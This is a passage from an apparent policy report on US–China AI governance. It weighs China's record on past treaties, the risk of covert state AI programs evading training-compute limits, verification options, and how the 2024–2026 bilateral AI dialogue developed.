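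Beijing says that Hong Kong is an internal matter and that Britain has no right to supervise it. In 2017 a Foreign Ministry spokesman had already called the Joint Declaration a historical document with no practical significance. China never formally withdrew from the declaration, but it openly abandoned it in practice. The promise lasted 23 years, until the Party came to see the protected freedoms as a threat to its rule. An AI limit that lasted as long would satisfy many of its supporters, but Washington couldn't rule out an earlier crisis.

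### Nuclear inspections and nuclear tests

In 1985 China unexpectedly offered at an IAEA meeting to open some of its civilian nuclear plants to inspection (Los Angeles Times, *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*). The IAEA lists the resulting agreement as in force since September 1989. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency found for 2024 that nuclear material at selected sites in China and the other four recognised nuclear powers either remained in peaceful use or had been withdrawn from inspection under the agreed rules.

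China's record here is good, but the promise is easy to keep because China chooses the sites and may legally make weapons elsewhere. According to Hiroshima for Peace, its agreement also doesn't provide for "complementary access", the extra visits that the IAEA can make in some other countries.

Promising not to test nuclear weapons was much harder for China. It had carried out 45 tests between 1964 and 1996, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so a ban left China with far less data for designing new warheads. China then stopped testing and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the US Senate later rejected.

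In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the treaty. In 2019 Washington had expressed only "concerns". In its public compliance report, the US State Department (2025) had noted no new problems with China's testing moratorium, though it remained concerned about a lack of transparency.

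DiNanno said China had hidden the explosion by muffling it in an underground cavity, a method called "decoupling". Liang cites a 2012 estimate that decoupling in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-tonne test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes.

The treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2026), says its sensors recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart at the time in question. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, but these events were far smaller, so it couldn't tell what caused them. The Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR found a signal that could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in satellite images but didn't rule out a hidden one.

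China calls the accusation groundless and says that Washington wants a pretext for resuming its own tests, as Donald Trump had said he would do. In *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Ambassador Li Song cites the CTBTO's earlier statement that it had detected nothing consistent with a test. But the CTBTO's network can't identify explosions this small, so its statement doesn't clear China. The ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) says that China has always kept the moratorium and points to the treaty's monitoring stations on Chinese soil.

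The treaty provides for on-site inspections that might help settle the question, but they can't begin until nine more countries, including China and the United States, ratify it. In September 2026 the two governments were quietly discussing American doubts about the moratorium, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). Days later, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). By October the two sides had discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea that China reportedly raised first (CNA, *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites*, 2026).

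Nobody has detected a large Chinese nuclear test since 1996, although there is a dispute over small explosions. For 30 years, China appears to have kept the part of its promise that outsiders can check, even though the promise limits its most important weapons. Nobody outside China can be confident that it has kept the rest.

Compliance is even harder to verify when a ban has no inspectors. China joined the treaty banning biological weapons in 1984, but the US State Department thinks it had a biological weapons program until at least the late 1980s. The department says it lacks the information to determine whether China ever eliminated the program.

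### Sorting the cases

The table compares the cases by whether outsiders could check compliance, how precise each promise was, and whether it affected China's core security or the Party's hold on power. The WTO appears twice because China treated tariffs and rulings differently from broader reforms.

| Promise | Outside check | Precise terms | Security or Party rule at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
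| WTO tariffs and rulings | Strong | Yes | Rarely | Mostly kept, often late |
| WTO market reforms | Partial | No | Partly | Mostly unmet, according to Washington |
| Phase One purchases | Strong | Yes | No | Missed |
| CFC-11 ban | Strong but slow | Yes | No | Companies broke it; Beijing restored it |
| Commercial cyber theft | Partial | Partly | Partly | Improved, then worsened, according to Washington |
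| Civilian nuclear inspections | Strong at chosen sites | Yes | No | Kept |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Strong for large tests | Yes | Yes | Large tests stopped; small ones disputed |
| Spratly Islands | Strong | No | Yes | Broken |
| Hong Kong | Strong | Partly | Yes | Broken after 23 years |

China's interests seem to explain the results better than the other two features. In the four cases that had little effect on security or Party rule, China kept its promise or returned to compliance in all but Phase One. It broke its promises on the Spratlys and Hong Kong, where the stakes for security or Party rule were higher.

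Outside checks alone didn't keep China from breaking its commitments, even when everyone could see the violations, as with the missiles, the new election rules and the missing purchases. Checks worked better when another government could impose penalties, such as WTO tariffs or the threatened sanctions over hacking. Precise terms helped in the WTO, but they didn't get China to make the purchases it had promised in the Phase One trade deal.

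Nine rows are far too few to separate the effects of three features. The features also tend to occur together, because governments write vaguer promises about the things they care about most. Only the test moratorium combines precise terms, a serious outside check and a core security interest, and it is also the only commitment whose result is disputed.

This pattern proves little, as a rough calculation shows. If we treat every compliance rate as equally likely at the outset and the cases as random draws, three successes in four low-stakes cases give a 90% probability that the true rate is between 34% and 92%. The two high-stakes cases, excluding the disputed moratorium, were both failures, which gives a range of 2% to 63%. The ranges overlap, and the real uncertainty is larger because the cases aren't random draws.

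### Ordinary great power or habitual cheat?

Some scholars think China behaves much like other powerful countries. In *China, the United States, and Global Order* (2011), Rosemary Foot and Andrew Walter compared the two countries in five areas, including the use of force and nuclear proliferation, and found that both had mixed records. On this view, China follows rules that suit it and resists those that don't, as the United States has done with the treaties it left.

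American officials often see China as habitually evading its commitments. In February 2022, the US Trade Representative told Congress that China had a poor record of complying with WTO rules. Weitz reports that officials have also complained that China's nuclear arsenal has "no limits, no transparency, no declarations, and no controls". But that complaint is mostly about limits China never accepted, rather than promises it broke.

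The two sides disagree partly because they count different things, so both can be right. Scholars who count WTO rulings will find that China usually changed the rule at issue when it lost, while officials who count market reforms will find that the Party still directs much of the economy. However, Foot and Walter's conclusion is only limited reassurance about AI, because an agreement that one hidden violation could ruin would need better compliance than great powers usually achieve.

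### The closest match for an AI limit

People who disagree about an AI agreement also choose different precedents. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes binding limits and cites Japan's exit from the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons, but neither is evidence about China. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade, is more hopeful. Andrade argues that trade controls failed because too many companies could evade them, whereas only about two dozen organisations across both countries train the most advanced AI. That would make a limit easier to enforce, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government would want to enforce one.

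The CFC-11 case is the closest precedent for an AI agreement if the main danger is a company breaking the rules for profit. The test moratorium is a closer precedent if the danger is a secret state program, because outsiders can detect large violations but not small ones. The cyber pledge resembles a limit that exempts military work, and Xi's remark about the Spratlys resembles a summit statement about undefined "guardrails".

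Under the same rough method, estimated compliance averages 67% for the low-stakes cases and 25% for the high-stakes ones. In the earlier example with early warning, restraint was worthwhile if the chance of compliance exceeded one third. A reader who treats AI as an ordinary industry would therefore accept the deal, while one who treats it as a core security interest would reject it.

Beijing's export controls and its travel limits on researchers suggest that it sees advanced AI as a security matter, so Washington should give more weight to the high-stakes cases in China's compliance record. But unlike Hong Kong's freedoms, an AI limit might seem to the Party to protect its rule if it feared losing control of the technology, which would give it its own reason to comply.

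The test moratorium also suggests setting the limit on training runs at a level where inspectors can detect violations. If they can reliably detect runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but not above 10²⁴, China's 30 years without a detected large nuclear test are some reason to expect it to keep the higher limit, but much weaker evidence that it would keep the lower one.

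## Covert state programs outside limits on commercial firms

Inspectors could check every commercial data centre in both countries and still miss a dangerous training run by a military or intelligence agency. A limit that binds only companies, as most existing AI law does, wouldn't even forbid such a run.

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity". The exemption therefore covers contractors as well as ministries. The Act applies again if someone uses the system for civilian purposes, but a model that stays on a classified network remains exempt.

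The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States signed in September 2024, has a similar gap. Article 3 lets governments exempt work that protects their national security, provided they respect international law. It also places "matters relating to national defence" outside the convention's scope.

If a US–China agreement copied the European wording, a lab that had reached the limit could take a defence contract and carry on with a larger training run. This would not break the agreement, but it would leave the other country just as far behind as a violation would. Negotiators could easily write that the limit applies to governments too, but the history of arms control gives two reasons to doubt that the wording would be enough.

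### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products while developing biological weapons for the military. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later said that it employed about 30,000 people in the late 1980s, and that the whole Soviet program, including military and agricultural institutes, employed about 60,000.

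The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a leak from the plant, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists found this plausible. Proof came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons program. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

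A program with tens of thousands of staff ran for about 16 years before a senior insider exposed it. A covert AI project might need only hundreds of researchers, which would leave far fewer people who could defect.

Alibek also said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was cheating. He changed his mind only when he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no program. The United States had ended its program in 1969 but had given Moscow no way to confirm it. A government that keeps an agreement but can't prove it may therefore help persuade its rival to cheat.

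### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. The inspectors accounted for the declared material and reported no violation. But through the 1980s Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

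The program came to light only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. A defector described the enrichment equipment, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness of a country's declaration and its completeness. Before 1991 it mostly checked correctness. Its safeguards aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), but checking declared stores for missing fuel does little to help inspectors find an undeclared building.

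After Iraq, the agency began using satellite images, intelligence from member states and environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear work. In 1997 it adopted a model Additional Protocol, under which governments declare much more and inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually on 24 hours' notice. However, the American version lets Washington exclude activities of direct national security significance, and China's doesn't provide for visits to undeclared places. Both governments kept their militaries out of this reform, but they would have to open their military data centres to verify limits on AI.

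### State AI programs on the public record

China's military buys a great deal of AI. Researchers at Georgetown University counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024 to more than 1,500 organisations, many of them private companies or universities. Reuters found about a dozen military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models. Most of the published contracts are for applications, such as analysing images or helping commanders plan. They don't show that the military is training its own frontier models, though a secret project to do so would be unlikely to appear in a public tender.

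More is known about the American programs, and some are very large. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In October the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, announced that Argonne National Laboratory would get Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which is meant to link the department's computers and scientific data into one AI platform.

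The intelligence agencies may be adding much more. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) describes a secret $9 billion package to help agencies such as the NSA and CIA buy advanced chips and infrastructure. It is a machine-written summary of news reports, so it is weak evidence for the details. If the figure is right, the package exceeds the $7 billion that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives as the hardware cost of the world's most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025. The summary also says that a chip shortage had forced the agencies to rely on Anthropic's models, even though the government had blacklisted the company. This suggests that the US government lagged behind American companies in mid-2026.

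Washington could catch up if it chose to. The research group Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a national project could find 7.4 gigawatts of power without much difficulty, about 25 times what the 2025 supercomputer needed. A project of that size would be impossible to hide, but Washington wouldn't need one that big to break a limit.

### How large a project could stay hidden

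*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how well outsiders can find AI data centres of different sizes using satellites, electricity records and company documents. It measured size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The table adds the number of operations each cluster could perform in a year at half its peak speed, the speed assumed in the 2025 treaty draft.

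| H100-equivalents | Power | Operations in a year | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Mostly yes; difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Mostly yes, unless a state is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Much harder, even if nobody is hiding it |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Almost impossible from outside |

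China's record on large nuclear tests gives some reason to expect it to keep a limit that inspectors can check. The candidate limit of 10²⁶ FLOP may be too low to check, because about 3,200 chips could complete a run of that size in a year, and a cluster that small is already hard to find. If a state is patient enough to let a run take a year, the lowest limit that outsiders could reliably monitor may be closer to 10²⁷ FLOP, which would require about 32,000 chips running for a year. This estimate assumes that the state isn't very good at concealment.

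Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold of 10,000 chips is uncertain. It rests on one open study, whose image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do much better. But researchers have traced only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Further work could trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain untraced.

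Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Cottier and Bye estimate that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The million or so untraced chips would therefore have nearly as much computing power as Colossus 2, or about 12 times as much as Horinger.

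Horinger was easy to find. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that builders began clearing land in October 2023 and that the first building was running by June 2025, which gave any foreign government with satellite images 20 months' warning. The site's capacity is harder to measure, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Images also can't show whose work the chips are doing. Epoch AI concedes in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it". A state could therefore run a covert program inside a known building, as Iraq did.

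China's shortage of chips makes it easier for Washington to detect a covert Chinese program. Horinger had used about 11% of all the Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's main AI processor, sold by the end of March 2026. A secret site of the same size would noticeably reduce China's supply, unless it ran on smuggled Nvidia chips. Outsiders would be less likely to notice the same number of chips missing from America's much larger stocks. Beijing therefore has more reason to worry about a hidden American project than Washington does about a Chinese one, at least while the export controls work.

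For this reason many researchers would rather track chips than search for buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat, and conclude that tracking chips through their narrow supply chain would be more reliable. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could monitor all new chips, but existing chips would be harder to track.

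*Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote "AI 2027", gives the most detailed estimate of how much AI compute a state could hide under a verified deal between the United States and China. In its model, China has an 80% chance of being able to divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without Washington getting unambiguous proof, if Beijing starts a year before the deal and both governments are competent. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than xAI's Colossus 2 data center has today, because the scenario assumes the world will have about 200 million by 2029.

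Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that a covert project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The forecasters' best guess is that cutting compute tenfold makes AI-driven progress six times slower, with a range of 3.5 to 8. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, 1.5% of the compute would slow progress about 26-fold, so six months of work would take 13 years, or about five years at the low end of the range. The forecasters say they disagreed among themselves about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

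Better algorithms will shrink all these margins. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a model takes 100,000 chips now, matching it would take 10,000 in about two years at the slow rate, or in under seven months at the fast rate. Developers are also getting better at training a model across many smaller sites, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes, which makes inspections less useful.

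A covert program might not need to train a large model at first. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, and that no government could prove it had deleted every copy. By late 2026 the leading American labs had models stronger than any they had released, and AI was doing a growing share of their research. A state that kept such a model could use it to design the next one. Relying on AI for research would also weaken one of the better warning signs. Few people can advance the frontier, so rivals might notice if a government recruited many of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including some aimed at covert projects, but methods that rely on watching human researchers will catch less as AI does more of the work.

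In the earlier example, a government could tolerate about a 7% chance of hidden cheating. If it sees a 30% chance (an invented figure) that its rival will try to cheat, inspectors and spies would have to catch at least 77% of attempts in time. Perhaps they could do that for projects the size of Horinger, but nobody has shown that they could catch close to that share of 3,000-chip projects.

### Would a limit on firms alone be worth having?

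Negotiators have faced a similar choice before. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Washington and Moscow disagreed over how many inspections a year a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow on Soviet soil. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets offered three. They settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but still allowed underground tests.

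The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it didn't slow the arms race much. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all underground. A limit on companies might likewise do little to slow AI development. Researchers who could no longer train larger models at OpenAI or DeepSeek might take government jobs, and governments could buy the chips that companies no longer needed. The race would continue with less publicity and probably less outside criticism of its safety.

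There is still a good case in 2026 for limiting firms alone, because companies are ahead of the state. If the intelligence agencies depend on Anthropic, stopping the companies would stop most frontier development until the state had built its own labs. A freeze would also make state programs easier to notice. An order for 50,000 chips attracts little attention during a boom, but it would stand out if every company had stopped expanding.

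Whether the benefit lasts depends on the exemption's wording. If it covers any work for a military customer, as the European one does, companies will keep their researchers and continue the work under military contracts. If it covers only what government employees do on government computers, and the agreement caps the number of those computers, the companies will at least have to stop. A government that signed the first version should expect to gain a year or two from the limit. The second could be worth much more, but only if each side could count the other's military chips.

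### What each military would have to reveal

Extending the limits to state programs would require each military to disclose how many AI chips it has and where they are, and then to show that it isn't using them for a banned training run. Barnett expects that states may refuse to open sensitive data centres and classified research programs. A government with no covert program would face the same demand, because its rival would need evidence that none existed.

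China's military has reason both to want inspections of American military AI and to fear inspections of its own. A New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found that military researchers worry that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles (Stanciuc, 2026, *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). Chinese inspectors would therefore most want to see the computers used for that work, which American officers would be least willing to show them. Beijing, in turn, might not want Washington to learn how few chips China's military has, or how many of them came from Nvidia.

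But militaries have accepted inspections this intrusive. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases and counted warheads that the host had covered, so they learned the number without seeing the design. Scher and Thiergart suggest a comparable arrangement for AI, in which inspectors would limit how much data can flow in and out of each small group of chips. The military could still run existing models on the chips, but couldn't join the groups together for a large training run. The inspectors would need to enter the building and check the cables, but wouldn't need to see any code.

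A compromise that required less inspection would let each military keep a fixed number of chips and use them as it liked. An allowance of 10,000 H100s would make a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP meaningless, but the same chips would need more than three years to reach a ceiling of 10²⁷. Of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four have a numerical ceiling, and two of those set it at 10²⁷. People who think much smaller training runs are dangerous would reject this compromise, and they would have to persuade both militaries to accept closer inspection instead.

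Neither military is ready to have its AI work verified. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) suggests starting with an official dialogue on military AI. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) proposes an exchange between verification experts and warns against planning only for the worst case. Experts could test verification equipment at an ordinary data centre long before anyone asked to enter a military one. Classified research would remain the hardest to verify, because inspectors would have to interview the researchers, and neither the NSA nor China's Ministry of State Security is likely to give the other side a list of its AI researchers.

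## What Washington and Beijing believe about each other's promises

No military will want to open its data centres to a rival that its government expects to cheat. Outsiders can't directly observe what either government expects, because officials choose their public words for effect. But the two governments have met repeatedly to discuss AI since 2024 and published separate accounts of most of the meetings, so outsiders can compare what each was willing to say officially.

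### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. The talks produced no joint statement. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while China's Foreign Ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two governments held no second round under Biden.

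Both governments' accounts of the Lima meeting that November included the pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, so neither could later deny having agreed to it. But the pledge was only a political commitment, and neither side offered the other a way to check compliance.

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 added little on paper. He and Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither side's account explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. Chinese academics were more positive. Fudan University (2026) argued that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments.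 The American specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the newly announced channels for dialogue would achieve.

The talks became more specific in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Bessent had said beforehand that he was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

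A vice premier can make commitments on behalf of far more of the Chinese state than the Foreign Ministry department head who led the delegation in Geneva. But putting AI into the trade talks also makes it easier for either government to exchange a safety promise for concessions on tariffs or chips.

Xi then visited Washington, where he called for AI safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. The two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel in separate lists that didn't quite match. The White House said that they had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", as reproduced in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It also said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese list,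 Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November 2026". The name hardly matters, but since the two governments gave different accounts of it, they will need to draft any limit on AI much more carefully.

Neither list defined an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. People close to the Chinese negotiators blamed these gaps on a lack of time and said the two sides planned to discuss specifics in November, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The account argued that the channel couldn't remain a verbal promise. It said the governments should settle which events they must report, how quickly,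 and what would happen if one of them failed to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there is less evidence of what they agreed than the headlines implied. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from press reports. The official Chinese account, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. In it, Xi says only that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

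The main evidence for the agreement on military AI is a television interview that Bessent gave the next day, and he described the agreement in two ways. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A drone that picked its own targets would violate the first version but might not violate the second. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

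It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. The talks were still pending on 17 November. A week later, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a caption above the legal scholar Gilad Abiri's article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the session as scheduled for that month. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview mentions a session. IANS had suggested in September that the "next exchange" might mean the leaders' meeting. If so, both governments could say they had kept the promise even if the officials who were supposed to define an incident had not met.

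### Chinese doubts about American promises

Chinese officials have complained for years that Washington leaves agreements. When Trump announced in 2020 that the United States would quit the World Health Organization, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said the United States was addicted to quitting. The complaint is partly propaganda, but the United States had recently left other agreements.

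Chip controls provoke a different objection, which is that Washington asks for cooperation while trying to hold China back. In March 2025 Foreign Minister Wang Yi called this kind of behaviour "two-faced" and said it damaged trust. A China Daily editorial made the same argument about AI on 12 November 2026, a week before the new American rule on rented chips took effect. It accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

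This suspicion is much older than the chip controls. Wang Jisi of Peking University and Kenneth Lieberthal of the Brookings Institution each described their own government's distrust of the other in *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (2012). Wang wrote that many Chinese officials believed the United States wanted above all to preserve its dominance and would try to constrain China's rise. To someone who believes this, an American proposal to freeze AI while American companies are ahead looks like another attempt to keep China behind. Better inspections wouldn't answer this objection, because the deal would seem unfair even if the United States complied with it.

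American elections are a separate problem. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they were "never going to have a problem" as long as both were in charge, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), but Trump is due to leave office in January 2029. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named shifting politics in Washington among the threats to the détente. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, welcomed the September agreements partly because working-level contacts could make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than personal diplomacy alone.

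Beijing's purchases may be better evidence of its beliefs than its officials' statements. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200 chip, but Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chip industry. If Beijing trusted Washington to keep supplying chips, it would have less reason to turn them down. But China also wants a domestic chip industry for its own sake, so the small number of orders doesn't prove that it expects to be cut off.

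### American doubts about Chinese promises

Asked about pausing AI in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times, Vice President JD Vance expressed the main American fear. He wondered whether China would pause too, and said that otherwise Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Vance didn't claim to know that Beijing would cheat, but someone who expects so large a loss would reject a deal over even a modest chance of cheating.

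Other officials point to what China is already doing. Before the Beijing summit, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Bessent, who negotiated the dialogue, said after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead. He saw no conflict between that and the military understanding, but his remark suggests he would oppose a limit on training, which would stop American labs from extending their lead.

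Many American analysts also think Beijing talks to gain time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Xi's language about strategic stability appeared aimed at prolonging the trade truce, winning China more strategic space, and heading off new tariffs and export controls. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) expects future engagement to consist of managing tensions and "testing commitments" without resolving the main conflicts.

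Each side suspects the other of using AI talks to improve its position in the race. The suspicion is hard to disprove, because a sincere government would also welcome more time and fewer restrictions. Lieberthal noted in 2012 that American leaders tend to consider democracies inherently more trustworthy than authoritarian states, and Beijing's statements about AI are unlikely to change that view.

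### How Washington came to believe Gorbachev

American officials have revised beliefs like these before. When Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, most of them expected any Soviet offer to be a trick, but by 1990 few did. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), explains the change with a theory of costly signals. A gesture builds trust if a government with hostile intentions would find it too risky but a sincere government would accept the risk.

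Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere Chinese government would gain 10 from winning American trust, and one planning to cheat would gain 12. Either would lose 1 by making a summit pledge, so both would make it and Washington would learn nothing about which one it faced. If foreigners metered China's largest data centres, the sincere government might lose 3 from reduced secrecy, while the cheating one might lose 15 because it would have to abandon or move its hidden work. Only the sincere government would then agree to the metering.

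Gorbachev's early gestures did not meet this standard. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda, noting that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. Moscow kept its moratorium for about 18 months and then resumed testing. An announcement that Chinese labs would pause training would get the same response if the labs had just released their best models.

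Later steps were harder to fake. The INF Treaty of 1987 required the Soviet Union to destroy many more missiles than the United States and to admit inspectors. Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan in May 1988. That December, Gorbachev announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, which would make a surprise attack on the West more difficult. Even so, Brent Scowcroft, George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, warned in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over. Most remaining sceptics changed their minds only when Moscow let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

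*Knowing the Adversary* (2014), by Keren Yarhi-Milo, uses archival records to show that officials who saw the same Soviet signals reached different conclusions at different times. Ronald Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, relied heavily on their private meetings with Soviet leaders and changed their minds fairly early, while Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger stayed hostile. The intelligence agencies paid more attention to Soviet military capabilities. If the pattern holds for AI, Trump's friendship with Xi could persuade Trump to trust China's promises but do little to persuade the agencies, which would focus on how many chips China has.

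Different starting beliefs can explain some of the disagreement without any appeal to psychology. If a sincere government is four times as likely as a cheat to send a particular signal, someone who began with a 60% belief that China was sincere should move to 86% after seeing it, and someone who began at 10% should move to 31%. If sincere governments always comply and others never do, the first person would now accept a deal even under the earlier example's 80% threshold. The second would still fall just short of the one-third threshold for a deal with early warning.

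The Gorbachev years also suggest that general trust can't settle specific doubts. American officials correctly concluded that Gorbachev didn't plan to attack the West, but the Soviet agency Biopreparat was still developing biological weapons while he withdrew his tanks.

### Talk, parallel work or a treaty

The R Street Institute recommends that the two governments talk but sign no binding limits. This approach makes sense to anyone who thinks China would probably cheat and inspectors would probably miss it. Talking risks little, and it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent gave similar reasons for the dialogue, including preventing misunderstandings. But such talks leave both countries free to train whatever AI models they like.

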